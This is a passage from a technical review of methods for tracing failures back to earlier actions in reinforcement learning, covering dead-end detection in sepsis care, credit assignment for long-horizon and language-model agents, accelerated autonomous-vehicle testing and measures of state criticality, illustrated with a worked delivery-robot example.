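Under either assumption, the last avoidable action is the choice of speed, because it is the last point at which a different action could have prevented the crash. But the last avoidable action need not be a mistake. In the three runs that crashed after a slow crossing, it is again the choice of speed, because a fast crossing might have ended well by luck, although slow was the better choice. Only the turn raised the minimum risk in those runs.

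Neither division of the risk is simply the right one. The turn adds only 0.1 to the risk if we assume the best continuation, in which the robot then drives slowly. That is lenient, because this robot drives slowly only half the time. In other systems, neither the system nor its operators may have been able to achieve the best continuation.

Using the logged behaviour avoids that assumption but makes the blame for one action depend on the robot's other habits. If engineers made the robot drive slowly on every crossing, the same turn would add 0.04 instead of 0.12. This method also assigns no blame for consistent recklessness. If a robot always takes the ramp and always drives fast, its risk is 0.5 from the start, so neither the turn nor the speed adds anything and the whole increase is attributed to chance.

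Using the logged behaviour also gives the robot credit for good choices. When it chooses to drive slowly, for example, the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.10. No action can lower the risk under the best continuation, because the starting point already assumes the safest choice.

Engineers also can't determine which repair would help most from how risk is divided within one run. Both calculations assign more risk to the speed than to the turn. But banning fast driving would cut the expected number of crashes from 18 to 6, while banning the short route would cut it to 0. Banning the short route would also prevent low-speed crashes, which make up little of the risk in a run where the robot drove fast.

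### Backward reachability

Control engineers find dead ends by working backwards from the failure, a method called backward reachability. They start with the set of failed states and add every state from which all available actions lead into the set, repeating this until no more states qualify. For the robot, they would start with the crash and add the five steps of the slide, from last to first. They would not add the ramp, because the robot may still arrive at either speed.

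Many safety analyses assume the worst about chance events, so a state belongs to the set if bad luck could cause a failure whatever the system does. Both speeds can lead to a slide, so the ramp now joins the set. The junction does not, because the long route is always safe. Under this definition, the turn was the robot's last chance to guarantee a safe delivery. An investigator who asks whether the robot could still guarantee safety will therefore pick an earlier action than one who asks whether it could still avoid the crash.

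Probabilities connect this approach to value functions. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a study of robot planning, scores plans by the probability of reaching the goal before a failure. This probability equals the value function if a run ends as soon as the robot reaches the goal or fails, and the next state depends only on the current one. States with high values then approximate the set from which the robot can probably reach its goal. The backward calculation needs a model of how the system behaves. Engineers can build one for an aircraft but not for a severely ill patient, so the values for patients have to come from data.

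### Septic patients in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied their method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They selected 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died, from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The records contained 44 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for 25 possible actions. A neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and the D-network and R-network estimated the value of every treatment in that state.

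The researchers chose the thresholds from the data. A red flag required a Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a Q_R of 0.75 or lower. They tested the method on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used in training, 282 of whom died.

They conclude that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. This figure comes from treatments given 24 hours before the end of the record, when 12.2% had a red flag among patients who died and 0.6% among survivors. The data include at most 282 patients who died, so 12.2% is no more than about 34 treatments. Requiring both networks to agree reduced false alarms, since the D-network alone would have flagged 16.3% of treatments among patients who died and 1.1% among survivors.

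A red flag means that the estimated risk of death after a treatment was high. This may be because the patient was already dying, so the flag does not show that the treatment did harm. The robot's steering during the slide would also get a red flag at every step, although no steering command made the crash more likely. To show that a treatment reduced a patient's chances, one has to compare it with the alternatives in the same state. Fatemi and colleagues made this comparison for a smaller group and found that the treatments given had clearly lower estimated values than the best fifth of those available. However, the same networks produced the estimates for treatments that the patients never received.

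The thresholds are also far below certain death. Taken at face value, a Q_D of −0.25 means at least a 25% risk of death, so fast driving on the ramp would get a red flag too. The researchers warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends. Four hours before the end, the method had red-flagged the state of only 22% of the patients who died, compared with 0.3% of survivors.

Fatemi and colleagues' other main claim is that their method gives 4 to 8 hours of warning. They aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors at the moment of the first flag, including flags from a looser "yellow" threshold. The estimated values turned downwards 4 to 8 hours, or one to two time steps, before that flag. In their introduction, they describe the deterioration as visible 4 to 8 hours before clinical interventions. But in their results, the doses of fluids and vasopressors rise sharply just as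 the estimated values turn downwards. The doctors seem to have been responding already, so the study does not establish that the method would have warned them earlier.

### Hidden causes and untried treatments

Doctors see things that the database doesn't contain. If a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest, a doctor may give a high dose of vasopressors, and the patient may then die of the illness. A network given only the measurements and the dose can learn that high doses lead to death.

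The robot example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the ramp is sometimes icy, and the robot detects ice but does not log it. It drives slowly on ice, where it crashes 60% of the time but would crash 90% of the time at high speed. It drives fast on water, where it crashes 50% of the time but would crash only 10% of the time at low speed. The log shows a higher crash rate for slow driving than for fast driving, although slow driving is safer on both surfaces.

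Fatemi and colleagues point out that, before the first flag, the survivors and the patients who died had similar estimated values and similar organ failure scores. They take this as evidence that the two groups did not differ from the start, but it covers only what the hospital recorded. They did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review the flags, and they leave the causal questions to future work.

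Decisions to stop treatment also make it harder to tell whether a death was unavoidable. The researchers support their dead ends with doctors' and nurses' notes, including some about moving a patient to comfort care only. Such notes show that staff and families expected the patient to die. If they then withdrew life support, the patient's death does not show that continued treatment would have failed.

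Calling a state a dead end also means claiming that every possible action leads to failure, including actions nobody tried. All 18 of the robot's slides ended in a crash, but if it had a 15% chance of escaping each slide, it would still crash all 18 times about one time in twenty. The log also covers only the steering commands that the robot tried. Sepsis patients have 25 possible treatments at every step, and a network has little data for estimating the value of a treatment that similar patients rarely received.

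Fatemi and colleagues judged a patient's state by the median value of the 25 treatments to limit the effect of bad guesses, although their definition of a dead end depends on the best treatment. If 12 of the treatments would save a patient and 13 would not, their method could mark the state as a dead end.

The definition of a bad ending also affects which failures an analysis can find. The study counts a death only if it occurred within 48 hours of the last observation, so it would miss a treatment whose harm appears weeks later. The results of *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) suggest that such a window can be too short, although the paper doesn't study dead ends. In records of 47,144 intensive-care stays, policies that aimed only to reduce pain led to actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. This association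 doesn't prove that the drugs caused the deaths.

### Warnings based on the worst outcomes

An average can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) therefore estimates the whole distribution of returns after each treatment. It then averages only the worst outcomes, such as the bottom 10%, to get a measure called conditional value at risk. It also penalises high estimates of value during training, to keep the networks from overestimating the value of treatments that rarely occur in the data.

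The worst-case average is never higher than the ordinary average, so it produces at least as many warnings at the same threshold. The robot's slow crossing, for example, ends in a crash 10% of the time, so the worst 10% of outcomes are all crashes and their average is −1, the same value as for a slide. With exact distributions, this measure could not distinguish the safest way to cross the ramp from a certain crash. Learned distributions are approximations and may not be as extreme, but a flag based on them is still an early warning of risk and weaker evidence that failure was unavoidable.

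Killian and colleagues tested the method on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom had died, from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. On average, it raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier than the 2021 method. But it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so earlier flags alone are not evidence that the method is better.

The area under the ROC curve is more informative. It measures how well the flags separate the patients who died from the survivors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It rose from 0.66 with the 2021 method to 0.79. Either the training penalty or the distributions alone would have raised it to 0.77. Killian and colleagues also warn that doctors may base decisions on information such as a patient's lifestyle or insurance status, and they make no causal claims about treatments.

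### Restarting a software agent

Researchers can often return a software agent to an earlier state and let it try again, which they cannot do with a patient. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied language-model agents that fix faults in real programs. For 47 failed runs of one agent, they rebuilt the state after many of the steps and let the agent continue from there, about 331 times per run on average. The share of continuations from each point that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. In each continuation the agent behaves as it usually does, as in the second calculation for the robot.

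They define a *point of no return* as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. They found one in each of the 47 runs. It came a median of six steps after the largest single drop in the chance of success, so the agent was often in serious trouble before its failure was nearly certain.

A point of no return is a weaker claim than a dead end. It allows a small chance of success, and it applies only to this agent with the steps it has left, so a stronger agent might still recover. To check the effect of the step limit, Shen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on ten runs with the full number of steps restored. In six, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position. Where the result changed, the drop moved later, so part of the late loss in the original analysis came from the agent running out of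 steps.

They also divide the loss among the steps, so that the shares in a failed run add up to 1. Each share is the fall in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance at the start. For the robot, the chance falls from 0.82 to 0.70 at the turn, and to 0 once it drives fast and begins to slide. The turn gets 15% of the loss and the choice of speed gets 85%. The second share is so large because each step is measured together with the environment's response, so it includes the bad luck of the slide. The shares are due entirely to the agent's actions only when the environment has no chance events.

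*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) adds a test of whether an error was avoidable. A teacher model, which helps to train the agent, continues from the error in some attempts and undoes it in others, with the same number of steps left. If at least half of the attempts that continue from the error succeed, the state is recoverable. If at most a quarter of them succeed, but at least half of the attempts that undo the error succeed, the error is irreversible but was avoidable. All other cases count as ambiguous.

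By this standard, a good driver who took over during the robot's slide would never deliver the parcel, but one who took over just before the robot chose its speed would deliver it 90% of the time. The slide is therefore irreversible but avoidable. The labels depend on the teacher's ability, so a state may count as recoverable even if the agent that made the error could not have recovered from it.

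## Why long delays make failures hard to attribute

In the robot's failed run, only five steps lie between the last avoidable action and the crash, so an engineer can check each one by hand. When hundreds of steps lie between an error and the failure, more steps could be the cause, and more chance events and later choices affect the outcome. Many methods also give distant consequences less weight, and the system has more time to correct an error before it does harm.

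### The number of candidates

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and exactly one of them is the error that caused the failure. A detector, which could be a program or a person, flags suspicious steps and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average it flags 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 innocent steps. Even if it never misses the true error, only about one flag in eleven is right:

1 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

In the robot's seven-step run, about 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct in the 1,000-step run, the detector could flag no more than about one in 9,000 of the steps that did not cause the failure. If two errors together caused the failure, the analyst has 499,500 pairs of steps to consider.

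The number of candidates also depends on what counts as a step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a set-up in which agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that checks whole turns would raise less than one false flag per run on average, while one that checks each token would raise about 1,300. But a flagged turn may contain thousands of tokens, so the analyst still has to find the error within it.

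### Chance events and later choices

What happens after an early action also affects the result. Suppose the robot's first route of the day changes its score for that day by one point on average, and each of *k* later deliveries adds or subtracts one point at random. These deliveries give the day's score a variance of *k*. If an engineer compares *n* days on each route, the estimated difference between the routes has a variance of 2*k*/*n*. For the effect to be twice its standard error, *n* must be 8*k*, which is 80 days on each route with 10 later deliveries and 8,000 days with 1,000.

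Averaging the results of complete runs in this way is called Monte Carlo estimation. Temporal-difference learning avoids some of the variance by updating the value of each step from the estimated value of the next one. But these estimates start out wrong, and information about the outcome has to pass back through every later step to reach an early one. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the error can grow exponentially with the delay. Learned values can therefore be least reliable for early actions.

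### Discounting and the horizon error

With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 200 steps away counts for about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one. An analyst can avoid this by not discounting, as in the robot example, but then later chance events also count in full. If every step adds or subtracts one point at random, the undiscounted return of a 1,000-step run has a variance of 1,000. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the variance to at most 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50. Discounting therefore makes estimates much steadier, but it can hide the distant effects the analyst is looking for.

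A related error arises when researchers simulate only part of what follows an action. To estimate the cost of bad choices, Grushin and colleagues compare the rewards with and without a change in the agent's actions, and stop counting after *h* steps. The *horizon error* is the share of the discounted difference that comes after that point. If Δrₖ is the difference in reward *k* steps after the change begins, then

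horizon error = (γʰΔrₕ + γʰ⁺¹Δrₕ₊₁ + …) / (Δr₀ + γΔr₁ + γ²Δr₂ + …)

Grushin and colleagues assume that rewards are stationary, meaning that the expected difference is the same at every step. It then cancels out and leaves two geometric series:

expected horizon error = [γʰ/(1 − γ)] / [1/(1 − γ)] = γʰ

For an error of 5% with γ = 0.99, *h* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the simulation needs 299 steps. With γ = 0.999, it needs 2,995.

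Failures often violate the stationarity assumption, because the whole penalty comes at the end. If a change causes a crash 400 steps later and doesn't affect rewards before then, a 299-step simulation misses its entire effect, and the horizon error is 100% instead of 5%. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a horizon so long that discounting makes any later reward negligible. At 400 steps, a crash with a reward of −1 counts for only −0.018. Leaving it out barely changes the discounted return, but the crash is just as serious. An analyst who wants to explain a crash should therefore simulate to the end of the run without discounting.

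### Errors that the system corrects

In Pong, an agent that moves the paddle the wrong way early usually has time to bring it back. Logs of long runs contain many such moves, so an early wrong move is weak evidence of what caused a later failure.

In a fictitious log of 1,000 robot runs, 200 contain an early deviation, such as a wrong turn near the depot. The robot recovers in 190 of these runs and fails because of the deviation in 10. The other 990 runs fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, which adds 19 failures among the 190 runs with a recovery and 80 among the 800 runs without a deviation.

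An analyst who reads only failed runs will find the deviation in 29 of them. It caused 10 of those failures, so blaming it every time would be wrong about two times in three. Runs with the deviation fail 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for runs without it. To blame the deviation for a particular failure, the analyst also needs evidence that its effects lasted until the failure. How often a system recovers depends partly on its policy.

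### Temporal credit assignment

*Temporal credit assignment* means dividing responsibility for an outcome among earlier actions. Marvin Minsky described the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A program that plays chess learns whether it won or lost, but the result depends on a very large number of decisions. Most later researchers have aimed to train better policies, so they measure how fast a system learns and seldom check whether the blamed step caused the failure.

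An older solution gives more credit to more recent actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) calls this using time as a proxy for relevance. For example, credit might be multiplied by 0.9 for each step back from the outcome. In the robot's failed run, the last steering command then gets the largest weight, 1, even though it had no effect, while the choice of speed gets 0.59 and the turn 0.53.

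### Return redistribution

RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward from the end of a run to the steps where the outcome became more or less likely. It trains a neural network on complete runs to predict the final return at every step from the states and actions so far. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its new reward. If the new rewards don't add up to the actual return, a correction at the end makes up the difference.

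Because the total for each run stays the same, the best policy does too. If the predictions are perfect, the expected new reward is a difference between two successive action values:

E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − Q^π(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so nothing remains for a learning program to trace back over a long delay. With perfect predictions, the robot's failed run looks like this:

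| Logged action | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn onto the short route | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Drive fast | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| First steering command in the slide | −1 | −0.50 |
| Four more steering commands | −1 | 0 |

The largest penalty falls on the first steering command, although the robot was already sliding by then. The network can only detect the slide at the next logged step, so bad luck on the ramp counts against whatever the robot did at that step. An analyst should therefore compare the rewards of different actions in the same state. In the first state of the slide, every steering command gets −0.50, so none is better than another. On the ramp, driving fast gets −0.20 and driving slowly gets +0.20, a gap of 0.40. At the junction, the short route gets −0.30 and the long route gets 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that such comparisons are valid, because the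 new rewards differ from the original action values by an amount that depends only on the state.

A network can also predict the outcome without learning what led to it. If the current state shows the robot skidding, the network can predict the crash from that state alone, without using the speed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To prevent it, they give the network the changes between successive steps, so that it has to retain information about earlier events to predict the outcome. They use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which stores information as it processes a sequence. In the version that *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes, training penalises wrong predictions at every step as well as at the end, so the network learns to predict the likely outcome early.

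Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on artificial tasks with known answers. In one, only the first two of 20 moves affected the return. The right moves lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any others gained 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the right moves much faster than the comparison methods, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and an ordinary learning program in 23. RUDDER's advantage was larger in four games the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, it moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. The researchers warn that RUDDER can produce false reward signals and that its network has trouble with very long sequences. In the Atari tests, they trained the network on pieces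 of 500 frames.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more likely an action is once the outcome is known. The *hindsight distribution* h(a | s, outcome) gives the probability that the system chose action *a* in state *s*, given what happened later. By Bayes' rule, dividing it by the policy's usual probability π(a | s) shows how much the action changed the chance of the outcome:

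h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference. The delay does not appear in the formula. For the robot, the ratios come straight from the log:

| Action | Share of all choices in that state | Share in runs that crashed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn onto the short route | 60% | 100% | 1.67 |
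| Drive fast on the ramp | 50% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Drive slowly on the ramp | 50% | 17% | 0.33 |

Every steering command during the slide has a ratio of 1, because the crash is certain with any of them. This method therefore assigns no blame to those commands, but it assigns equal blame to the turn and the high speed, because each raised the risk of a crash at that point by two thirds.

The tie disappears when the analyst compares differences. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculate an action's *advantage*, its value compared with the policy's usual choice, by multiplying each return by 1 − π/h and averaging over the runs with that action. For crashes, both actions have a factor of 0.4. A crash follows 30% of the turns and 50% of the fast crossings, so the advantages are −0.12 and −0.20. Their sizes match the risk each action added under the robot's logged behaviour. An analyst who reports only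 the ratios would miss that the choice of speed added more risk.

Hindsight reduces variance because rewards that an action did not affect drop out of its advantage. It also uses data more efficiently, since one run can provide information about actions the system did not take. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an agent that reaches a goal by a long detour when another action would have led there directly. An ordinary method credits the detour, but the hindsight distribution can also credit the direct action if other runs have shown where it leads.

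The hindsight distribution can be hard to estimate. For the robot's log, an analyst can do it by counting runs, but a self-driving car rarely meets the same situation twice. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual solution, a model that learns to predict which action was taken, given the state at the time and a later state. It also lists learning from limited data as an open question. Failures make this harder because they are rare, and even the ratio for slow driving on the ramp is based on three crashes.

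The method also works only if the system varies its choices. If a robot always takes the ramp and always drives fast, every ratio is 1, so the method assigns it no blame. The division of risk under the logged behaviour has the same limitation.

### Credit assignment since 2023

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises several methods that followed RUDDER. One fits a reward to each state-action pair so that the rewards in a run add up to its return. Another spreads the return evenly over all steps, so every step of a failed run gets the same blame. A third fits the return using random subsets of the steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

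*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) builds a graph of which events explain which others and uses it to redistribute rewards. It passes the reward from the outcome to the events that explain it, then to the events that explain those, until an event has no earlier explanation, the reward becomes too small, or the chain reaches a maximum length. The total reward stays the same, as in RUDDER, but a wrong explanation puts the blame on the wrong step.

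Much of the recent work concerns language models. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. A common way to train these models is to score several complete runs of the same task and give every token in a run the same credit. If a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's formula to segments of a model's written reasoning, so each segment gets credit for the change in expected return. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisier. It sets the mixture at each step based on how improbable the model's words were under the model itself. This takes almost no extra computation, but when used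 to find errors, it could overlook a mistake to which the model gave a high probability.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model to estimate the hindsight distribution. The method adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. It divides this score by the average for the run, so an action gets more credit if it fits the outcome better than the other actions do. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

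These gains show that the scores help training, but not that they would find errors in failed runs. The method multiplies each score by the run's final reward, so if a failed run earns 0, every step gets 0 and the results can't distinguish one action from another.

Better estimates cannot solve the problem if the log omits something that affected both the action and the outcome. Zhang proves that, in such a case, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether an action helped or did harm. For example, suppose an agent opens files in two equally common formats. It always uses tool A for one format and tool B for the other, and it always succeeds, but the log does not record the format. The log would be the same whether A can open both formats and B only its own, or the reverse. In the first case, using A for every file would succeed 50 percentage points more often than using B for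 every file. In the second, it would succeed 50 points less often.

### Removing the steps that do not matter

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) shortens the delay by leaving out steps at which no choice matters. The researchers wanted to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes, which takes a very large number of tests in ordinary traffic. If a crash has probability *p* per test, estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 1.645²/(0.3²*p*) ≈ 30/*p* tests, or enough to produce about 30 crashes. One simulated car crashed in 1.58 out of every 10 million tests, so estimating its crash rate needed 190 million tests.

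To get crashes sooner, the researchers trained the vehicles around the car to provoke crashes. This training had the same attribution problem, because each crash gave one reward for a long series of manoeuvres, most of which did not contribute to the crash.

Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if every action in it has the same expected outcome, so that Q^π(s, a) = V^π(s) for all *a*. They remove these states and connect each critical state directly to the next one. In the robot's failed run, this removes the five states of the slide and connects the choice of speed directly to the crash. The discount factor then applies once per critical state instead of once per step. If only two of the 200 steps before a crash are critical, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the crash a weight of 0.99² ≈ 98% instead of 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

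The removal does not bias the training. A learning program adjusts the probability of each action according to its value, so the expected adjustment in state *s* is proportional to

Σ Q^π(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where the sum covers all actions, and ∇ is the change with respect to the policy's parameters. In an uncritical state, Q^π(s, a) is the same for every action and moves outside the sum. What remains is the change in the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1, so the expected adjustment is zero. In any single run, however, the adjustment is usually not zero, and these random adjustments add noise. Feng and colleagues prove that removing them never increases the variance. They also prove that, if a step's noise is unrelated to whether it is critical, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps that remain. They consider this assumption valid early in training.

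In a first experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and earned a reward only if the car crashed. The method removed 99.3% of the steps, so the variance should have fallen by about the same percentage. The network learned to cause more crashes, while the same program trained on all the steps made no progress.

In the main tests, the surrounding vehicles mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that the network had learned. This made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic, the researchers weighted each crash by the probability of that run in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test traffic.

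The method reached the required precision after about 91,000 simulated tests instead of 190 million, making it roughly 2,100 times faster. Across seven simulated highway settings, the speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times, and at a simulated roundabout it was about 2,400 times.

The often-quoted 100,000-fold acceleration comes from two test tracks in Michigan, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles that appeared in its camera images. The method needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. However, the researchers simplified the model of ordinary traffic for these tracks, because even the accelerated tests would otherwise have been too much work for a university group. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

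An analyst could use the same idea to filter a log. If the filter reduces 1,000 steps to seven, a step flagged by the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is the true error about 94% of the time instead of 9%. This assumes that the true error is among the seven.

If a filter removes a critical state, the actions in that state no longer receive any credit or blame, which introduces a bias that more data cannot correct. Keeping an uncritical state adds noise, but more data can reduce it. Feng and colleagues therefore require the remaining states to include all the critical ones.

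They cannot check their definition directly, so they estimate the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. A similar filter on the robot's log would keep the slide, where a crash is close but no action can change the outcome. If the filter covered only the next six steps, it would remove the junction, just as a six-step recording window would, and the analyst would never consider the other route.

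In the traffic tests, the surrounding vehicles would drive normally in a wrongly removed state, so crashes that begin there would be as rare as in ordinary traffic. A type of crash that occurs once in 100 million tests would almost certainly not appear in 91,000. The estimated crash rate would therefore usually be slightly too low.

Feng and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing their results with 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. The rates of four types of crash agreed within the precision of the tests. But at the reported crash rate, the ordinary tests would have produced only about 37 crashes. A type that made up a tenth of them would have appeared about four times, too few to show whether the method had underestimated its rate.

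## Measuring how much each choice of action mattered

Feng and colleagues' filter separates states where the choice of action matters from states where it does not. If hundreds of critical steps remain, an analyst also needs to know how much each one mattered so they can read the most important ones first.

### The gap between the best and the worst action

The simplest score is the difference in value between the best and the worst available action:

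gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the robot acts optimally after each step, the gap is 0.4 on the ramp (−0.1 for driving slowly versus −0.5 for driving fast), 0.1 at the junction (0 versus −0.1) and 0 during the slide. Sorting the steps of the failed run by this gap puts the choice of speed first, the turn second and the five steering commands last.

The order can change with the continuation. If the robot always drives fast on the ramp, the short route has a value of −0.5. The gap at the junction is then 0.5, which is larger than the gap on the ramp.

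*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the best action's value with the average over all actions instead of with the worst. It calls a state critical if this gap exceeds a chosen threshold, so the score measures how much worse a random choice would be on average. Grushin and colleagues give an example of a system with 21 actions. In one state, a single action earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100. In another state, the rewards run from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. The gap between best and worst is 200 in both. The gap between best and average is about 190 in the first state and 100 in the second, because a random choice in the first state is almost always bad. The variance of the rewards, which some researchers use as a score, is higher in the second state.

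Huang and colleagues also tried scoring states by the policy's entropy, which requires no action values. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so low entropy means that it strongly prefers a few actions. This score works only if training rewards the policy for acting randomly wherever doing so loses little reward. Otherwise, the policy may settle on one action in nearly every state, making nearly every state look critical. The researchers found action values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

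The researchers wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They logged 10,000 steps of a simulated driving policy, took the most critical 10%, grouped similar states into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state from each. Sixty participants judged two policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple situations. Participants who had seen the critical states chose to take control from the weaker policy significantly more often, but those who had watched a one-minute drive or seen random states did not. Trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

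HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, also summarises an agent's behaviour for people. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists it with the work of Huang and colleagues among the methods that use the value function to find important steps.

### High stakes and mistakes

A large gap means that a lot depended on the choice, but not that the system chose badly. The gap on the ramp is 0.4 in all 60 crossings, including the 30 in which the robot drove slowly. To find mistakes, an analyst has to compare the action in the log with the best one available:

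shortfall(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

| Logged action | Gap in that state | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.1 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slow on the ramp | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fast on the ramp | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Any steering command in the slide | 0 | 0 |

The shortfalls equal the risk that each action added under the best continuation.

The values need to come from a source other than the system under investigation, because many systems pick the action with the highest estimated value. Measured by their own estimates, the shortfall is 0 at every step, even when the action is a bad one. Suppose the robot wrongly estimates the value of driving fast on the ramp at −0.05 and correctly estimates that of driving slowly at −0.1. Driving fast then looks like the right choice, and the gap is only 0.05, so the choice seems to matter little. An analyst can get independent values from a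 simulator, from a separately trained model or, as in the robot's case, by counting outcomes in the log.

Huang and colleagues use the term *false negative* for a critical state that the policy does not treat as critical, such as a red light at which a car's policy has not learned to stop. They showed 72 participants sets of critical states from Pong, and some sets contained a deliberate error. A wrong action in one of the states clearly lowered participants' trust, but leaving out a critical state did not lower it significantly. Someone who reviews only the highest-scoring steps of a log may likewise fail to notice that an important step is missing.

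### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues wanted a ground truth against which to check quick scores such as the gap. They define *true criticality* as the reward a system can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for *n* steps from step *t*:

c(t, n; π) = E_π[R] − E_π′(t, n)[R]

Here R is the return from step *t* onwards. The perturbed policy π′(t, n) matches the system's policy π except during those *n* steps, when it picks uniformly at random from all available actions, including the one the system would have chosen. The system then resumes control from the resulting state. The result is in the units of the task, such as points in a game, so it is easier to interpret than a difference between probabilities.

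A careful robot always takes the long route and would drive slowly if it ever reached the ramp. One random action at the junction sends it to the ramp half the time, where it crashes 10% of the time, so the true criticality is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With two random actions, its speed on the ramp is also random, which raises the crash rate there to 30% and the true criticality to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the robot is already on the ramp, one random action raises its crash risk from 0.1 to 0.3, so the true criticality is 0.2.

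An exact calculation has to cover every possible sequence of random actions. With five actions and 16 random steps, there are about 150 billion sequences. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate the average by simulation:

1. Run the system up to step *t* and save the state of the simulator.
2. Continue with the system's own actions and record the total reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take *n* random actions, let the system continue and record the reward again.
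4. Repeat the third step with new random actions, then subtract the average reward from the reward in the second step.

They ran at least ten trials for each estimate and added more until the 95% margin of error was at most 0.2 units of reward. They stopped each simulation after 459 steps, which under their assumptions limits the error caused by stopping early to about 1%.

If the environment contains chance events, an engineer also needs to repeat the run with the system's own actions. If the simulator cannot save its state, the engineer can replay the whole run from the start, but only if there are no chance events. The method would not work for a robot on a real wet ramp, where chance events occur and states cannot be saved.

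A more basic difficulty is that true criticality depends on the system's own policy, so it can be zero or negative when that policy is at fault. On the same ramp, a robot that always drives slowly has a true criticality of 0.2. The robot in the log picks each speed half the time, so random choice changes nothing and its true criticality is 0. A robot that always drives fast has a true criticality of −0.2, because random choice would make it safer.

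Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and considered measuring the loss against the best possible policy instead, but finding that policy may be infeasible. The limitation matters more for tracing failures than for supervising a good system, since one would expect to find bad choices in a failed run. True criticality also averages over random actions, whereas changing one chosen action and replaying the run tests a specific alternative.

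### Proxy scores and safety margins

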